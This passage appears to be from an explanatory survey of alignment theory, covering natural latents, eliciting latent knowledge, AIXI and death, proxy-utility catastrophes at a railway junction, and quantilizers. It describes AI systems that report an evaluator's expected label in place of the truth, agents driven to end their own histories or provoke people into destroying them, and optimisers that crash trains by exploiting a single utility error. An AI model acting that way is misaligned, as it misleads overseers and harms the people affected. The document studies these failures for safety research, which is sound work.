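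Wentworth thinks there is hope for the problem in some cases. A tree is a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and examining one tree gives information about others. An alien with a very different model could find that pattern useful too.

### When two models must share a concept

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) turns this idea into a theorem. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observations but may explain them with different latent variables. Each agent's variable must fully explain the connection between the observations, so that, given its value, neither observation gives further information about the other. Alice wants a guarantee that Bob's variable determines hers, whichever variable Bob uses.

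They prove that she has this guarantee exactly when each observation on its own determines her variable. The condition is necessary because Bob might use either observation as his latent variable, and the one he used would have to determine Alice's. It is sufficient because anything that each observation determines on its own is part of the connection between them, which Bob's variable has to explain.

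The theorem explains what happened in the corridor. Suppose the agent has a camera and a touch sensor, and each shows which end wall, if any, the agent is next to. Either sensor alone is enough to determine whether the agent is at the right end, so any model that explains why the sensors agree must contain that fact. Neither sensor distinguishes the second square from the third, so a new model need not contain anything that corresponds to "the third square".

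Exact cases are rare outside such examples, but Wentworth and Lorell show that the result holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately. Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. Alice's concept is which side came up more often in the first batch, and Bob's is the coin's bias. The second batch nearly always reveals which side came up more often in the first, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair toss. The theorem then guarantees that Bob's concept determines Alice's to within about 0.12 bits.

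Some concepts that people care about may not meet these conditions, and for some pairs of observations no latent variable meets them. The agents also have to agree about the two observations and fully explain the connection between them. Even then, Wentworth and Lorell say that the agents have to work out which words refer to which variables. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) instead requires that a concept and the rest of an agent's experience each be recoverable from the other. It also argues that good concepts are easy to align between minds, but treats them as open to revision, so passing this test once would not fix a goal permanently.

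Even if an AI shared all its developers' concepts, it might still not use the right one. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, study how to train an AI to report honestly what it believes about things its developers cannot observe. They deliberately leave out ontological differences by assuming that the developers and the AI use the same variables. In one example, an engineer labels code as correct or incorrect, and every label in training is right. During training, an AI that reports whether the code is correct gives the same answers as one that predicts the engineer's label. Their answers differ only later, on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find.

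Friedl and colleagues prove that training may produce the second AI whenever the evaluator would make mistakes somewhere outside the training data, provided that the training method doesn't favour one AI over another when both do equally well in training. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the AI can learn to predict, every AI that performs optimally will copy them. A training method that also examined the AI's internal workings might favour the honest one. But it would need to find the variable for "correct" inside the AI, and if the AI has its own ontology, there may be no such variable.

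## A choice between a safe action and one that may end the history

De Blanc's agent may be wrong about the length of its corridor, but in both of its models every step is followed by another. A delivery robot's history ends if it drives into the river. Its utility function therefore has to cover finite histories as well as infinite ones, and someone has to choose what utility to assign to a history that ends.

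Wyeth and Hutter's *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* gives an example in which an agent chooses between two actions at every step. Action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but with probability 1/2 the history ends before the reward arrives. Step t has weight 2⁻ᵗ, so the weights (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ...) sum to 1.

An agent that always takes action 1 gets a total of 1. An agent that always takes action 2 survives to collect payment t with probability 2⁻ᵗ, so it expects

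2 × (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 + 1/8 × 1/8 + …) = 2 × 1/3 = 2/3.

The safe action wins only because the sum leaves out the steps after the history ends, which amounts to giving each of them a utility of 0. On average, an agent that always takes action 2 lives through steps with a total weight of 1/3, and the other 2/3 comes after the end. If each step after the end has utility c instead, action 2 is worth 2/3 + 2c/3, and it beats the safe action once c exceeds 1/2.

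A single value of c may not be enough. A robot that finishes its round and switches itself off has ended its history, as has a robot at the bottom of the river, but the designers may rate the first outcome far above the second. Wyeth and Hutter's general version of AIXI therefore allows a separate utility for every finite history.

### Why subtracting a constant changes the choice

In ordinary utility theory, designers can add the same number to the utility of every outcome without changing any decision, because every action's expected utility changes by that number. Suppose they subtract 3 from both rewards here, so that action 1 gives a reward of −2 and action 2 gives −1. If ending still counts as 0, action 1 has an expected utility of −2 and action 2 has −1/3, so the agent now prefers the action that may end its history.

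The subtraction changed the choice because it applied only to steps before the history ended. An agent that always takes action 1 reaches every step and loses 3, while one that always takes action 2 loses only 1. To preserve the original choice, the designers would also have to subtract 3 from every step after the end. Action 2 would then be worth −1/3 − 2 = −7/3, and the safe action would be better by 1/3, as before. *On the Computability of AIXI* accordingly allows designers to rescale rewards freely only if the environment's probabilities add up to 1, which means that the history never stops.

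*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies this effect in AIXI and in a related agent that knows its true environment. It proves that such agents act as if death were a permanent state with a reward of 0, although their design doesn't specify that reward. If no reward is negative, the agent that knows its environment avoids any action that means certain immediate death, as long as some other action is worth more than 0. If all rewards are negative, it takes a fatal action whenever one is available.

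Those theorems cover only certain death. A merely risky action can become the best one while all the rewards are still positive:

| Subtracted from both rewards | Always action 1 | Always action 2 | Ending the history at once | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 | Action 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.47 | 0 | Action 2 |
| 3 | −2 | −0.33 | 0 | Ending at once |

In the middle row, the agent would refuse certain death but accepts an even chance of it at every step.

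Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that negative rewards could be useful because an agent that has them would destroy itself once it was competent enough to do so, instead of improving itself into a superintelligence. They concede that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk. Its rewards give it a reason to end its history but not to do so harmlessly, so it might, for example, provoke people into destroying it.

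The same mistake occurs in working software. In imitation learning, a program infers a reward function from an expert's demonstrations and then maximises it. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks, notes that many implementations wrongly give a value of zero to states that end a task. Two of its tasks differ only in their rewards, which are all +1 in one and all −1 in the other. In both, the program can end the task early or keep moving between two states until time runs out. An algorithm that gives every state a negative reward will end early, so it does well on the −1 task and badly on the +1 task. A good score on one task may therefore not measure how well the algorithm learns. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports experiments in which a common method with negative rewards failed to learn a task that could end in several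 ways.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) proposes learning a reward for the state after the end, just as for any other state. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a learned reward of −1 per step there makes ending worth 0.9 × (−1)/(1 − 0.9) = −9. *Analyzing and Bridging the Gap between Maximizing Total Reward and Discounted Reward* (2024) instead has designers set the value of ending. It recommends lowering that value when rewards are positive, so that the agent avoids ending, and raising it when they are negative, so that the agent finishes quickly. This advice works if the sign of the rewards reflects whether the designers want the task to end. After the subtraction of 3, the sign no longer reflects this, and raising the value of ending would make action 2 even more attractive.

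### Where the missing probability comes from

The environment in the example really can end, but AIXI's probabilities can add up to less than 1 even when nothing threatens it, because its prior includes programs that stop producing output. Suppose three programs still fit the agent's history. One, with probability 1/2, predicts that the next observation will be 0. Another, with probability 1/4, predicts a 1. The third, also with probability 1/4, runs forever without printing anything more. The agent then assigns a probability of 1/2 to observing 0 and 1/4 to observing 1, leaving 1/4 unassigned. This missing probability is called the semimeasure loss, because a semimeasure is an assignment of probabilities that may add up to less than 1.

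Designers cannot remove all the programs that stop, because no algorithm can identify them all. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) presents a related argument, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that no computable method can learn every computable sequence of zeros and ones. For any computable method, we can build a sequence by choosing at each step a digit to which the method gives a probability of at most a half. The sequence is computable because the method is, but the method never learns it. The universal prior covers every computable sequence, but it is not itself computable, and it has to include programs that may stop.

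*An anytime algorithm for mixing the computable measures*, a forum post that has not been peer reviewed, claims to give an algorithm that keeps revising its answers and combines only hypotheses whose probabilities add up to 1. If the proof is right, designers could avoid the missing probability, but they would still have to decide what utility to assign to the agent's destruction.

### Death or ignorance

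Wyeth and Hutter discuss two ways to interpret the missing probability. The first is that it is the chance that the history stops, as Martin and colleagues assume. The agent then has an ordinary probability distribution over finite and endless histories, and Wyeth and Hutter prove that each semimeasure determines exactly one such distribution. Once the designers assign a utility to every finite history, the agent can maximise expected utility in the usual way.

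Even then, the formula has to count rewards that the agent receives before the end. Hutter's original formula for AIXI counted only histories that continue forever. *On the Computability of AIXI* gives the example of an agent that can choose between a reward of 1, after which the environment ends, and a tiny reward followed by zeros forever. Under the original formula, the agent chooses the tiny reward. A later version of the formula corrects this.

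In the post *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*, Wyeth doubts that the missing probability has much to do with death. The universal prior tends to make stopping likely after histories with a short description, and many of those involve no danger. AIXI can also predict that its camera will go dark and its actions will be useless, as it might for a robot in the river, without expecting its history to end.

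Alternatively, the missing probability may represent ignorance. The program that never prints makes no prediction, so its probability of 1/4 could belong to either observation. The agent then has a set of probability distributions, in which the probability of a 0 ranges from 1/2 to 3/4. Such sets appeal to people who want to allow for all of an agent's hypotheses being false.

To choose an action, the agent has to reduce the set to one number. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, which in their setting is the lowest expected utility that any distribution in the set gives. Suppose an observation of 0 is worth 3 and an observation of 1 is worth 1. The worst distribution assigns the missing 1/4 to the 1, so the integral is 1/2 × 3 + 1/2 × 1 = 2. When no utility is negative, the definition gets the same result by adding up, over every level b, the probability that the agent is sure to have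 of getting at least b:

∫ ν(u ≥ b) db, from b = 0 upwards,

where ν is the semimeasure and u is the utility. Here the agent is certain of getting at least 1, and has a guaranteed probability of 1/2 of getting the further 2, so the total is 1 + 2 × 1/2 = 2.

When action 2 would end the history, the agent assumes that the history continues in the worst possible way. If a reward of 0 is possible, the worst continuation gives 0 at every step, and action 2 is worth 2/3, the same as under the death interpretation. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two interpretations always give the same values for discounted rewards if no reward is negative and 0 is a possible reward. But in their example the only possible rewards are 1 and 2. The worst continuation then gives a reward of 1 at every step, so action 2 is worth 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3, and the agent chooses it.

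Subtracting 3 from every reward no longer changes the decision, because the worst reward also falls by 3. But the designers still set c, now through the lowest reward on their list. If they add a reward of 0, the agent switches to the safe action, even if the environment never gives that reward. If they add −10, the value of action 2 falls to −6.

Action 1 is worth 1 before the subtraction and −2 after it, so the agent chooses as follows:

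| Treatment of the missing probability | Value of action 2 | Choice | Value after subtracting 3 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The history ends, and ending counts as 0 | 0.67 | Action 1 | −0.33 | Action 2 |
| Worst continuation, with rewards of 0, 1 or 2 possible | 0.67 | Action 1 | −2.33 | Action 1 |
| Worst continuation, with rewards of 1 or 2 possible | 1.33 | Action 2 | −1.67 | Action 2 |
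| The other predictions scaled up to total 1 | 2 | Action 2 | −1 | Action 2 |

The last row uses Solomonoff normalisation, which would change the earlier probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4 to 2/3 and 1/3. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), the universal prior predicts just as well after this change. Wyeth's post adds that only the normalised version can learn to predict selected digits of a sequence that an adversary partly controls. This makes normalisation attractive if the missing probability comes from programs that have merely stopped predicting. But if action 2 ends the history half the time, normalisation removes that risk entirely from the agent's calculation, and the agent expects to collect 2 at every step.

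Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst. A commenter on Wyeth's post offers a practical reason for some pessimism: an agent cannot improve outcomes it cannot predict, so those will probably be worse than the outcomes it controls. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) applies a related idea in agents that plan by the lowest expected value. According to the title, their advantage is in the worst case, which is what they plan for.

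### What the agent can compute

Assuming the worst also makes the agent's values easier to approximate. A program that estimates them begins with most of the hypotheses' predictions uncomputed, and computes more of them as it runs. If it treats everything not yet computed as the worst case, further computation can only raise the estimate. Wyeth and Hutter prove that under the Choquet integral a program can approach both the value of a policy and the value of the best policy from below, although it can never determine how close it is. Their proof requires a continuous utility function, and programs that can approach the utilities and the probabilities from below. Continuity also ensures that a best policy exists under either interpretation.

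The death interpretation offers no such guarantee when rewards can be negative. Suppose ending counts as 0 and the rewards are −2 and −1. The program's estimate then falls as it finds that more histories continue. If an agent with a slow computer treated every unfinished calculation as an ending, it would overrate any action whose results took a long time to work out. A faster computer would reduce that error, but it would not help the agent determine whether 0 was the right value for ending.

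The practical gain is limited for now. *On the Computability of AIXI* had already shown that, with the corrected formula, an algorithm that keeps revising its answers can find a nearly optimal policy for AIXI. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a post about the newer paper, Wyeth says that any safety application would come much later and that a safe and useful utility function will not be easy to write.

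### What an agent learns by surviving

An agent that assigns the right value to the history ending can still misjudge how likely that is. Suppose the agent is 99 per cent sure that action 2 ends the history half the time, and gives 1 per cent to the hypothesis that it never does. If ending is worth 0, the agent should take action 2 only if the safe hypothesis has a probability above 25 per cent. It therefore takes action 1 and, like the agent that never opened its door, learns nothing about action 2.

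Now suppose that random exploration makes the agent take action 2 six times, and it survives each time. Each survival doubles the odds of the safe hypothesis, because survival has probability 1 under that hypothesis, rather than 1/2. After six survivals, the safe hypothesis has a probability of 39 per cent, and the agent begins to take action 2 by choice, although the true risk is still one in two each time.

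No observation could have raised the agent's odds that the environment is risky, because the only evidence for the risk is the end of the agent's own history, which it does not observe. Martin and colleagues prove that as long as AIXI survives, it never gains confidence in a risky environment relative to an otherwise identical one without the risk. Its estimate of the chance of dying at the next step approaches zero along the path it follows, whatever the true chance is.

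The agent has applied Bayes's rule correctly, and someone who watched only this agent would reach the same conclusion. But someone who watched 64 such agents take action 2 six times would expect about 63 of them to end, and would learn the true risk. The same bias affects self-improvement, because a rewrite that breaks the agent also ends its history. A version that has survived a hundred risky rewrites has observed only successes. Its designers could correct the bias by keeping records of the copies that failed and including them in what the surviving version observes.

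## A railway junction run on a nearly correct utility function

The agent that survived six risky actions had the right utilities and misjudged a probability. Cross and colleagues describe an agent that knows exactly what its actions do but has one wrong utility. It controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. People would most like both trains to go straight on. An unnecessary turn slows a train down, and if both trains turn, they collide. The agent's proxy utility, the function it actually maximises, is wrong only about the collision:

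| Outcome | Intended utility | Proxy utility |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight on | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and collide | 0 | 1 |

A perfect maximiser of the proxy crashes the trains every time. To study weaker agents as well, Cross and colleagues use a number k for optimising power, which might rise as an agent improves itself. At k = 0 the outcomes keep their starting probabilities p. As k grows, more of the probability moves to the outcomes that the agent's utility function g ranks highest. One rule that does this, the Boltzmann optimiser, gives outcome x the probability

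p(x)e^(kg(x)) / Σ p(y)e^(kg(y)), summed over all outcomes y.

If the four outcomes start out equally likely, the results are:

| Optimising power | Chance of a collision | Expected proxy utility | Expected intended utility | Expected intended utility if the agent had the right function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.799 | 0.486 | 0.606 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.963 | 0.258 | 0.873 |
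| 50 | 99% | 0.999 | 0.006 | 0.900 |

By its own measure, the agent gets better with every increase in power.

At high power, the size of the error matters less than whether it makes the wrong outcome rank highest. If the agent valued the collision at 0.85, which is still badly wrong, its expected intended utility would be 0.57 at a power of 10 and 0.83 at 50. It would approach 0.9 as power grew, because going straight on would still rank highest. If the agent valued the collision at 0.91, more power would eventually make a collision almost certain.

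### Good results before the collision

No railway would install an agent that caused a collision a quarter of the time before it had optimised anything. Suppose instead that the collision starts with a probability of one in a million and the other three outcomes are equally likely:

| Optimising power | Chance of a collision | Expected intended utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.667 |
| 10 | 0.0007% | 0.873 |
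| 50 | 0.04% | 0.900 |
| 100 | 6% | 0.844 |
| 200 | 99.9% | 0.0006 |

This agent's results improve until its power reaches about 40, and they still look excellent at 50. Designers who raised its power in small steps would see the results begin to worsen, but a single upgrade from 50 to 200 would give them no such warning. Cross and colleagues fear a runaway of this kind, in which a system suddenly becomes much more capable without earlier signs of trouble.

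Making the collision less likely at the start helps little, because each unit of power multiplies the odds of a collision, relative to going straight on, by e^0.1, or about 1.1. If the collision started out a thousand times less likely, the agent would need only about 69 more units of power to reach the same odds.

### How few errors are enough

Cross and colleagues call a proxy catastrophic if expected intended utility falls to its lowest possible value as optimising power grows. This must happen for all starting probabilities that exclude no outcome and for every optimiser that meets their definition, not just Boltzmann's. They then ask what guarantee from training would rule out all such proxies.

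In a finite world, training guarantees that the proxy differs from the intended utility function on at most a share β of the outcomes. Theorem 4.1 covers intended functions that give no outcome the maximum utility of 1. Some catastrophic proxy then meets this guarantee exactly when β is at least one divided by the number of outcomes, because a single error is enough if it gives the worst outcome a utility of 1. A junction with 20 switches has 1,048,576 possible settings, so ruling out a catastrophic proxy would require β to be below about one in a million, where only the intended function meets the guarantee.

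The guarantee can be looser if people rate some outcomes as perfect. The agent's utilities also have a maximum of 1, so no outcome can rank above a perfect one that the agent values correctly. By Theorem 4.2, which assumes that the intended function takes at least three values, a proxy can be catastrophic only if it is wrong about every perfect outcome and at least one other. If a tenth of the settings at the larger junction were perfect, any β up to a tenth would exclude catastrophe.

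This still allows serious harm. Suppose going straight on had a utility of 1 in both functions and the agent's proxy also gave the collision a utility of 1. If both outcomes started out equally likely, a Boltzmann optimiser would cause a collision half the time. The proxy does not count as catastrophic, because a different optimiser could break the tie in favour of going straight on.

In a continuous world, a proxy utility function can be catastrophic even if training guarantees that it almost always closely matches the intended one. Cross and colleagues describe the state of such a world with n numbers between 0 and 1, such as the positions of atoms in a box. Utility functions are continuous and reach both 0 and 1. Training guarantees that, for states drawn from some sampling distribution, the probability that the proxy and the intended function differ by more than α is below β. They state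 in Theorem 5.1 that for every intended function and all positive α and β, however small, some catastrophic proxy meets this guarantee.

The proof adds a thin spike to the utility function at the worst state. Suppose a state is a single number x and its intended utility is also x. The proxy is 0.96x almost everywhere, but it rises steeply to 1 near x = 0. If the spike is 0.0025 wide, the proxy is wrong by more than 0.05 on only about 0.25 per cent of states. A Boltzmann optimiser that starts from a uniform distribution over states mostly aims for those near x = 1 until its power reaches about 151, after which it mostly aims for the spike. A thousand random checks would probably miss a spike a thousand times thinner, but the optimiser would still mostly aim for it once its power passed about 324.

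### Whether such proxies are likely

These theorems prove that harmful proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues describe the proxy with the spike as "not particularly natural" and expect most natural proxies to be well aligned if the guarantee is strong. Estimating the chance of catastrophe would require a probability distribution over the proxies that training might produce. They consider one that favours simple functions, but which functions count as simple depends on the choice of machine language. Leike and Hutter used the same freedom to construct dogmatic priors.

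The answer depends heavily on how errors arise. Suppose that one in every thousand settings of the 20 switches has the wrong utility, that each wrong utility is a random number between 0 and 1, and that no setting has an intended utility above 0.9. About 1,050 settings are then wrong, and about 105 of them have a proxy utility above 0.9. A perfect maximiser picks the setting with the highest proxy utility, which is in effect a random setting. It is very unlikely to be the worst one, but if most settings cause collisions, this one probably does too.

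Errors in a learned utility function are rarely so scattered. A function that has learned that two trains must not occupy the same track will apply this rule to thousands of settings, including many that never came up in training. If it has learned a wrong rule, the errors cover a large region, and tests are more likely to find them. The dangerous case is a rule that works in all the usual settings but fails in unusual ones that only a strong optimiser would reach.

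*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) is more pessimistic. Its title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. It argues that under strong optimisation the developer's utility plausibly starts to fall as the proxy rises, and that this is the default. The theorems about spikes do not support so strong a claim, because they do not establish how often training produces spikes.

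### Small errors everywhere or a large error somewhere

The junction may seem to contradict the finding of Tětek and colleagues that small errors in utility cause only limited losses. But their result limits the size of the error on every outcome, while the guarantee in the finite world limits only the share of outcomes with errors. For a single choice, an error of at most ε on every outcome can cost at most 2ε. Compare two proxies for the junction:

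| Outcome | Intended utility | Every utility wrong by 0.05 | Only the collision wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both go straight on | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.4 |
| Collision | 0 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Share of outcomes with errors | | 100% | 25% |
| Largest error | | 0.05 | 1 |
| Choice of a perfect maximiser | Straight on | Straight on | Collision |

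A test that counts errors would reject the harmless proxy and might accept the dangerous one. The bound on the largest error correctly passes the harmless proxy but, as with the chess program, guarantees nothing once a single error is large. In the continuous world, keeping the disagreement within α at every state would protect designers from spikes, if they could do it, because a perfect maximiser would then lose at most 2α.

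Testing a sample of outcomes shows roughly how common errors are but gives hardly any evidence about the size of the largest one. Designers could require the utility function to be smooth, so that an error cannot be confined to a tiny region. If utility can change by at most 10 per unit of distance, a spike of height 1 has to be at least a tenth of a unit wide, and random checks along a line would soon find it. With 20 dimensions, however, a spike in the corner that is a tenth of a unit wide in every direction fills only one part in 10²⁰ of the world, so random checks are very unlikely to find it.

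Whether an error is small also depends on how much reward the agent can get on average. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that gets a large reward M for reaching its goal, then spends a very long time in an ordinary state. The proxy is wrong at only one state, a stepping stone to the goal, where it gives a reward of M/20. Suppose M is 100 and the agent can reach the goal once every 100 steps. Pursuing the goal yields an average of 1 per step, while waiting at the stepping stone yields 5 per step by the proxy, so the agent waits there forever. The error is a twentieth of the largest reward but five times the average reward per step from pursuing the goal.

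### Leaving something out

So far the proxy has covered every outcome but given some the wrong utility. Designers may also leave out something people care about, as when the delivery robot's list of outcomes omitted the farmer's seedlings. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) describes each state of the world by a list of attributes, each with a lowest possible level. Resources are limited, so the agent cannot raise every attribute at once. The proxy increases with each attribute it includes and does not depend on the rest.

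They prove that if the agent's optimisation of the proxy settles on a state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest level in that state. Otherwise, the agent could lower an omitted attribute further and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes.

*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) illustrates this with two attributes, happiness x and beauty y. Neither can be negative, and limited resources require that 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20. Intended utility is x + y, which peaks at 6.64 when both are about 3.32. An agent that maximises only happiness ends at x = 4.25 and y = 0. If the world started with both attributes at 3, the agent has reduced intended utility from 6 to 4.25.

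Driving beauty to zero is not always a loss, however. If both attributes start at 2, the agent raises the total from 4 to 4.25. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add a compactness condition. If we ignore the lowest levels of the attributes, then for any level of utility, the states that reach it and that resources allow must form a closed and bounded set. They show that intended utility will then eventually fall below any given level, provided that some omitted attribute can sink low enough.

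Neth thinks this condition is too weak, because the attribute may not be able to fall that far. The example with happiness and beauty meets the condition, yet the agent does some good when it starts from 2 and 2, because beauty cannot fall below zero. Neth also thinks the condition is too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit. If we squeeze x + y into the range from 0 to 1 without changing the order of the states, the condition fails, but the agent still sacrifices all the beauty. Designers who bound an agent's utility to protect it from muggers would put it outside the theorem without making it any safer.

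Neth proposes a replacement called Actual Balance. It holds if some omitted attribute is currently above its lowest level, and every possible world with that attribute at its lowest level is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy then eventually makes things worse than they are now. In the example, the condition holds if the starting total is above 4.25. The condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, but designers can check it by asking, for each attribute they left out, whether the best world with that attribute at its lowest level would be worse than the present one. They don't need numerical utilities to answer.

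Neth's results describe where the agent ends up, but not how soon it gets there or whether a better proxy is worth finding. In the example, maximising happiness alone gives 2.40 less utility than the best possible world, so measuring beauty is worthwhile if doing so lowers utility by less than that. Neth cites experiments by Gao and colleagues as evidence that the pattern occurs outside toy examples. In those experiments, systems trained against a simplified reward model performed worse after too much optimisation.

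Mentioning every attribute does not fully solve the problem. Cross and colleagues consider proxies that increase with everything people value but weight those things differently than people do. They prove that any achievable state in which no attribute could rise without another falling maximises some such proxy. Their example is an agent that runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. Depending on the weights, it might serve as many meals as possible and give up satisfaction completely.

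How wrong the weights must be to do serious harm depends on which combinations are possible. In Neth's example, an agent that gives happiness twice the weight of beauty reaches a total of 6.47, a loss of only 0.17. It gives up all the beauty only if it gives happiness at least 19 times the weight. In this case, a moderate error in the weights does much less harm than leaving out a value entirely.

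### What counts as a catastrophe

Cross and colleagues define a full catastrophe as the worst possible outcome. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) want a definition that fits an agent that pursues the wrong goal without wanting to do harm. They compare the agent's performance with two others.

The higher level is the best that a policy can do without any information about the environment or about what people want. A humanoid robot with such a policy falls over and lies there, which is useless but does little damage. The lower level is the best that a highly capable agent can do, on average, if it maximises a reward function chosen without any such information. A capable robot with an arbitrary goal is more dangerous because its competence might let it rearrange the world in ways that leave almost nothing people value. Marklund and colleagues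 set a safety threshold between the two levels and call performance below it catastrophic.

They have since criticized this definition because it relies on a guess about what an agent with an arbitrary goal would achieve. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) replaces both reference levels. The baseline value is what people can expect if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value is what they can expect from a course of events that is unrelated to their preferences and has the shortest possible description as a program. The degree of catastrophe is the value the agent causes people to lose, as a fraction of the drop from the baseline value to the orthogonal value.

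In their main illustration, a person has spent a long time building a city in the computer game Minecraft. A short program can erase the city by filling the game's world with random blocks or with only air. Neither is the worst possible result. For a designer with a phobia of spiders, that might be a city of giant spiders. In a simpler example on a grid, they calculate a baseline value of about 7.8 and an orthogonal value of 0, so an agent that lowers the expected value to 3.9 is half catastrophic.

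This definition fits the usual worry about misaligned AI better, because it measures how much of what people have built would be lost. It works less well for small worlds like the junction, where one of the simplest things that can happen is that both trains always go straight on, which happens to be what people want.

### How much information a safe objective needs

Using their earlier definition, Marklund and colleagues calculate how much information a proxy must contain about people's preferences to be safe in the hands of a highly capable agent. Let V be the safety threshold. Let b be the level that an agent with an arbitrary goal reaches, plus half the standard deviation of its results. The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that understood the environment could bring it about, averaged over the environments it might be in. Let a be the highest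 attainability of any outcome. Their Theorem 1 states that a proxy can keep performance at or above V only if it contains at least

(1/a) × [V log₂(V/b) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − b))]

bits of information about the intended reward function.

The part in square brackets is roughly the information needed to pick out one safe outcome. The factor 1/a appears because that outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the designers need a list of other safe outcomes to fall back on. If each has a one in a million chance of being attainable, the list needs about a million entries.

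Marklund and colleagues conclude that the amount is impractically large, but moderate numbers do not bear this out. With a threshold of 0.5, the formula gives:

| Highest attainability a | Level b | Information required |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 | 2.3 million bits, or 0.29 megabytes |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 9.0 million bits, or 1.1 megabytes |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 165 million bits, or 21 megabytes |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.01 | 2.3 trillion bits, or 0.29 terabytes |
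| 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.01 | 2.3 million trillion bits, or 290,000 terabytes |

The amount in the first row is about the size of a short novel in plain text. Lowering b hardly strengthens the case that the requirement is impractical, because the requirement grows only with the logarithm of 1/b. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, since an outcome is a complete record of everything the agent will observe. But the formula counts only the information needed to find some safe outcome, not to describe it in full. For the formula to require a terabyte with a threshold of 0.5, b would have to be about 2 to the power −16 trillion. The case for an impractical requirement therefore depends mostly on very small attainabilities.

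Very small attainabilities are easy to find. Suppose the record includes 60 coin tosses that the agent cannot influence and whose results nobody cares about. No complete record then has an attainability above 2⁻⁶⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁸, and the formula requires hundreds of thousands of terabytes.

This absurd result comes from the theorem's assumption that each outcome's reward is independent of every other outcome's. Under this assumption, someone who learns that a collision is bad when the first coin lands heads still knows nothing about whether a collision is bad when the coin lands tails. Real preferences have patterns, and a designer can express "no collisions" in a few words.

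Marklund and colleagues recognise this limitation and extend the theorem to groups of outcomes, with the same reward throughout each group and independent rewards between groups. The formula stays the same, except that a is now the chance of attaining any outcome in the group. They argue that this chance may be no higher than for a single outcome, but they assume that the environment is deterministic and that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. These assumptions fail for the coins, because each sequence of tosses rules out every record with a different sequence but leaves one record that the agent can attain in which the trains don't collide. If the agent can attain the best group one time in a hundred, the requirement drops to 233 bits.

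The theorem also assumes that what is attainable is independent of what people want. But people shape the world to make bad outcomes difficult. Railway engineers, for example, build interlocking equipment that physically prevents conflicting switch settings. A sufficiently capable agent might get around such equipment, so this is a weaker objection than the one about patterns.

So the theorem shows that a safe objective is very hard to specify if preferences have no usable structure. The deciding question is whether human preferences have any, and we cannot answer it from the theorem.

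### Limiting the optimisation

If a proxy is safe only up to a certain power, designers can try to keep the agent below it. Marklund and colleagues consider an agent that starts from a distribution P₀ over the best uninformed policies. It then chooses the distribution P that maximises

λ × (expected proxy reward) − D(P ‖ P₀),

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and λ sets the strength of optimisation. The solution is a Boltzmann optimiser with λ as its power.

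Their Theorem 3, which they call Goldilocks' law, states that some proxy and some value of λ above zero improve on the uninformed policies, however few bits the designers can provide. The theorem requires only that some of these policies sometimes turn out better than others. For example, the agent at the junction with a one in a million chance of collision does best at a power of about 40, where its expected intended utility is just under 0.9.

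The theorem does not guarantee that the designers' own proxy will help, and it does not specify which λ to choose. A small amount of optimisation helps if the proxy and the intended utility are positively correlated under the starting probabilities. If the junction's four outcomes start out equally likely, the correlation is slightly negative, so even a little optimisation does harm. Developers already use similar limits when they keep a language model close to its original version during further training, or stop training early.

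Cross and colleagues recommend research on quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer picks at random from the top share q of actions, as ranked by the proxy, instead of taking the best one. If q is a tenth, no action can become more than ten times as likely as its starting probability. At the junction where the collision has a starting probability of one in a million, such an agent causes a collision once in 100,000 decisions and otherwise sends both trains straight on, however much computing power it has.

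The protection depends on the starting distribution. If all four outcomes start out equally likely and q is a quarter, the collision fills the whole top share, and the agent always chooses it. The risk also grows with the number of decisions. After 100,000 independent decisions with q at a tenth, the chance of at least one collision is 63 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent if the agent had followed the starting distribution.

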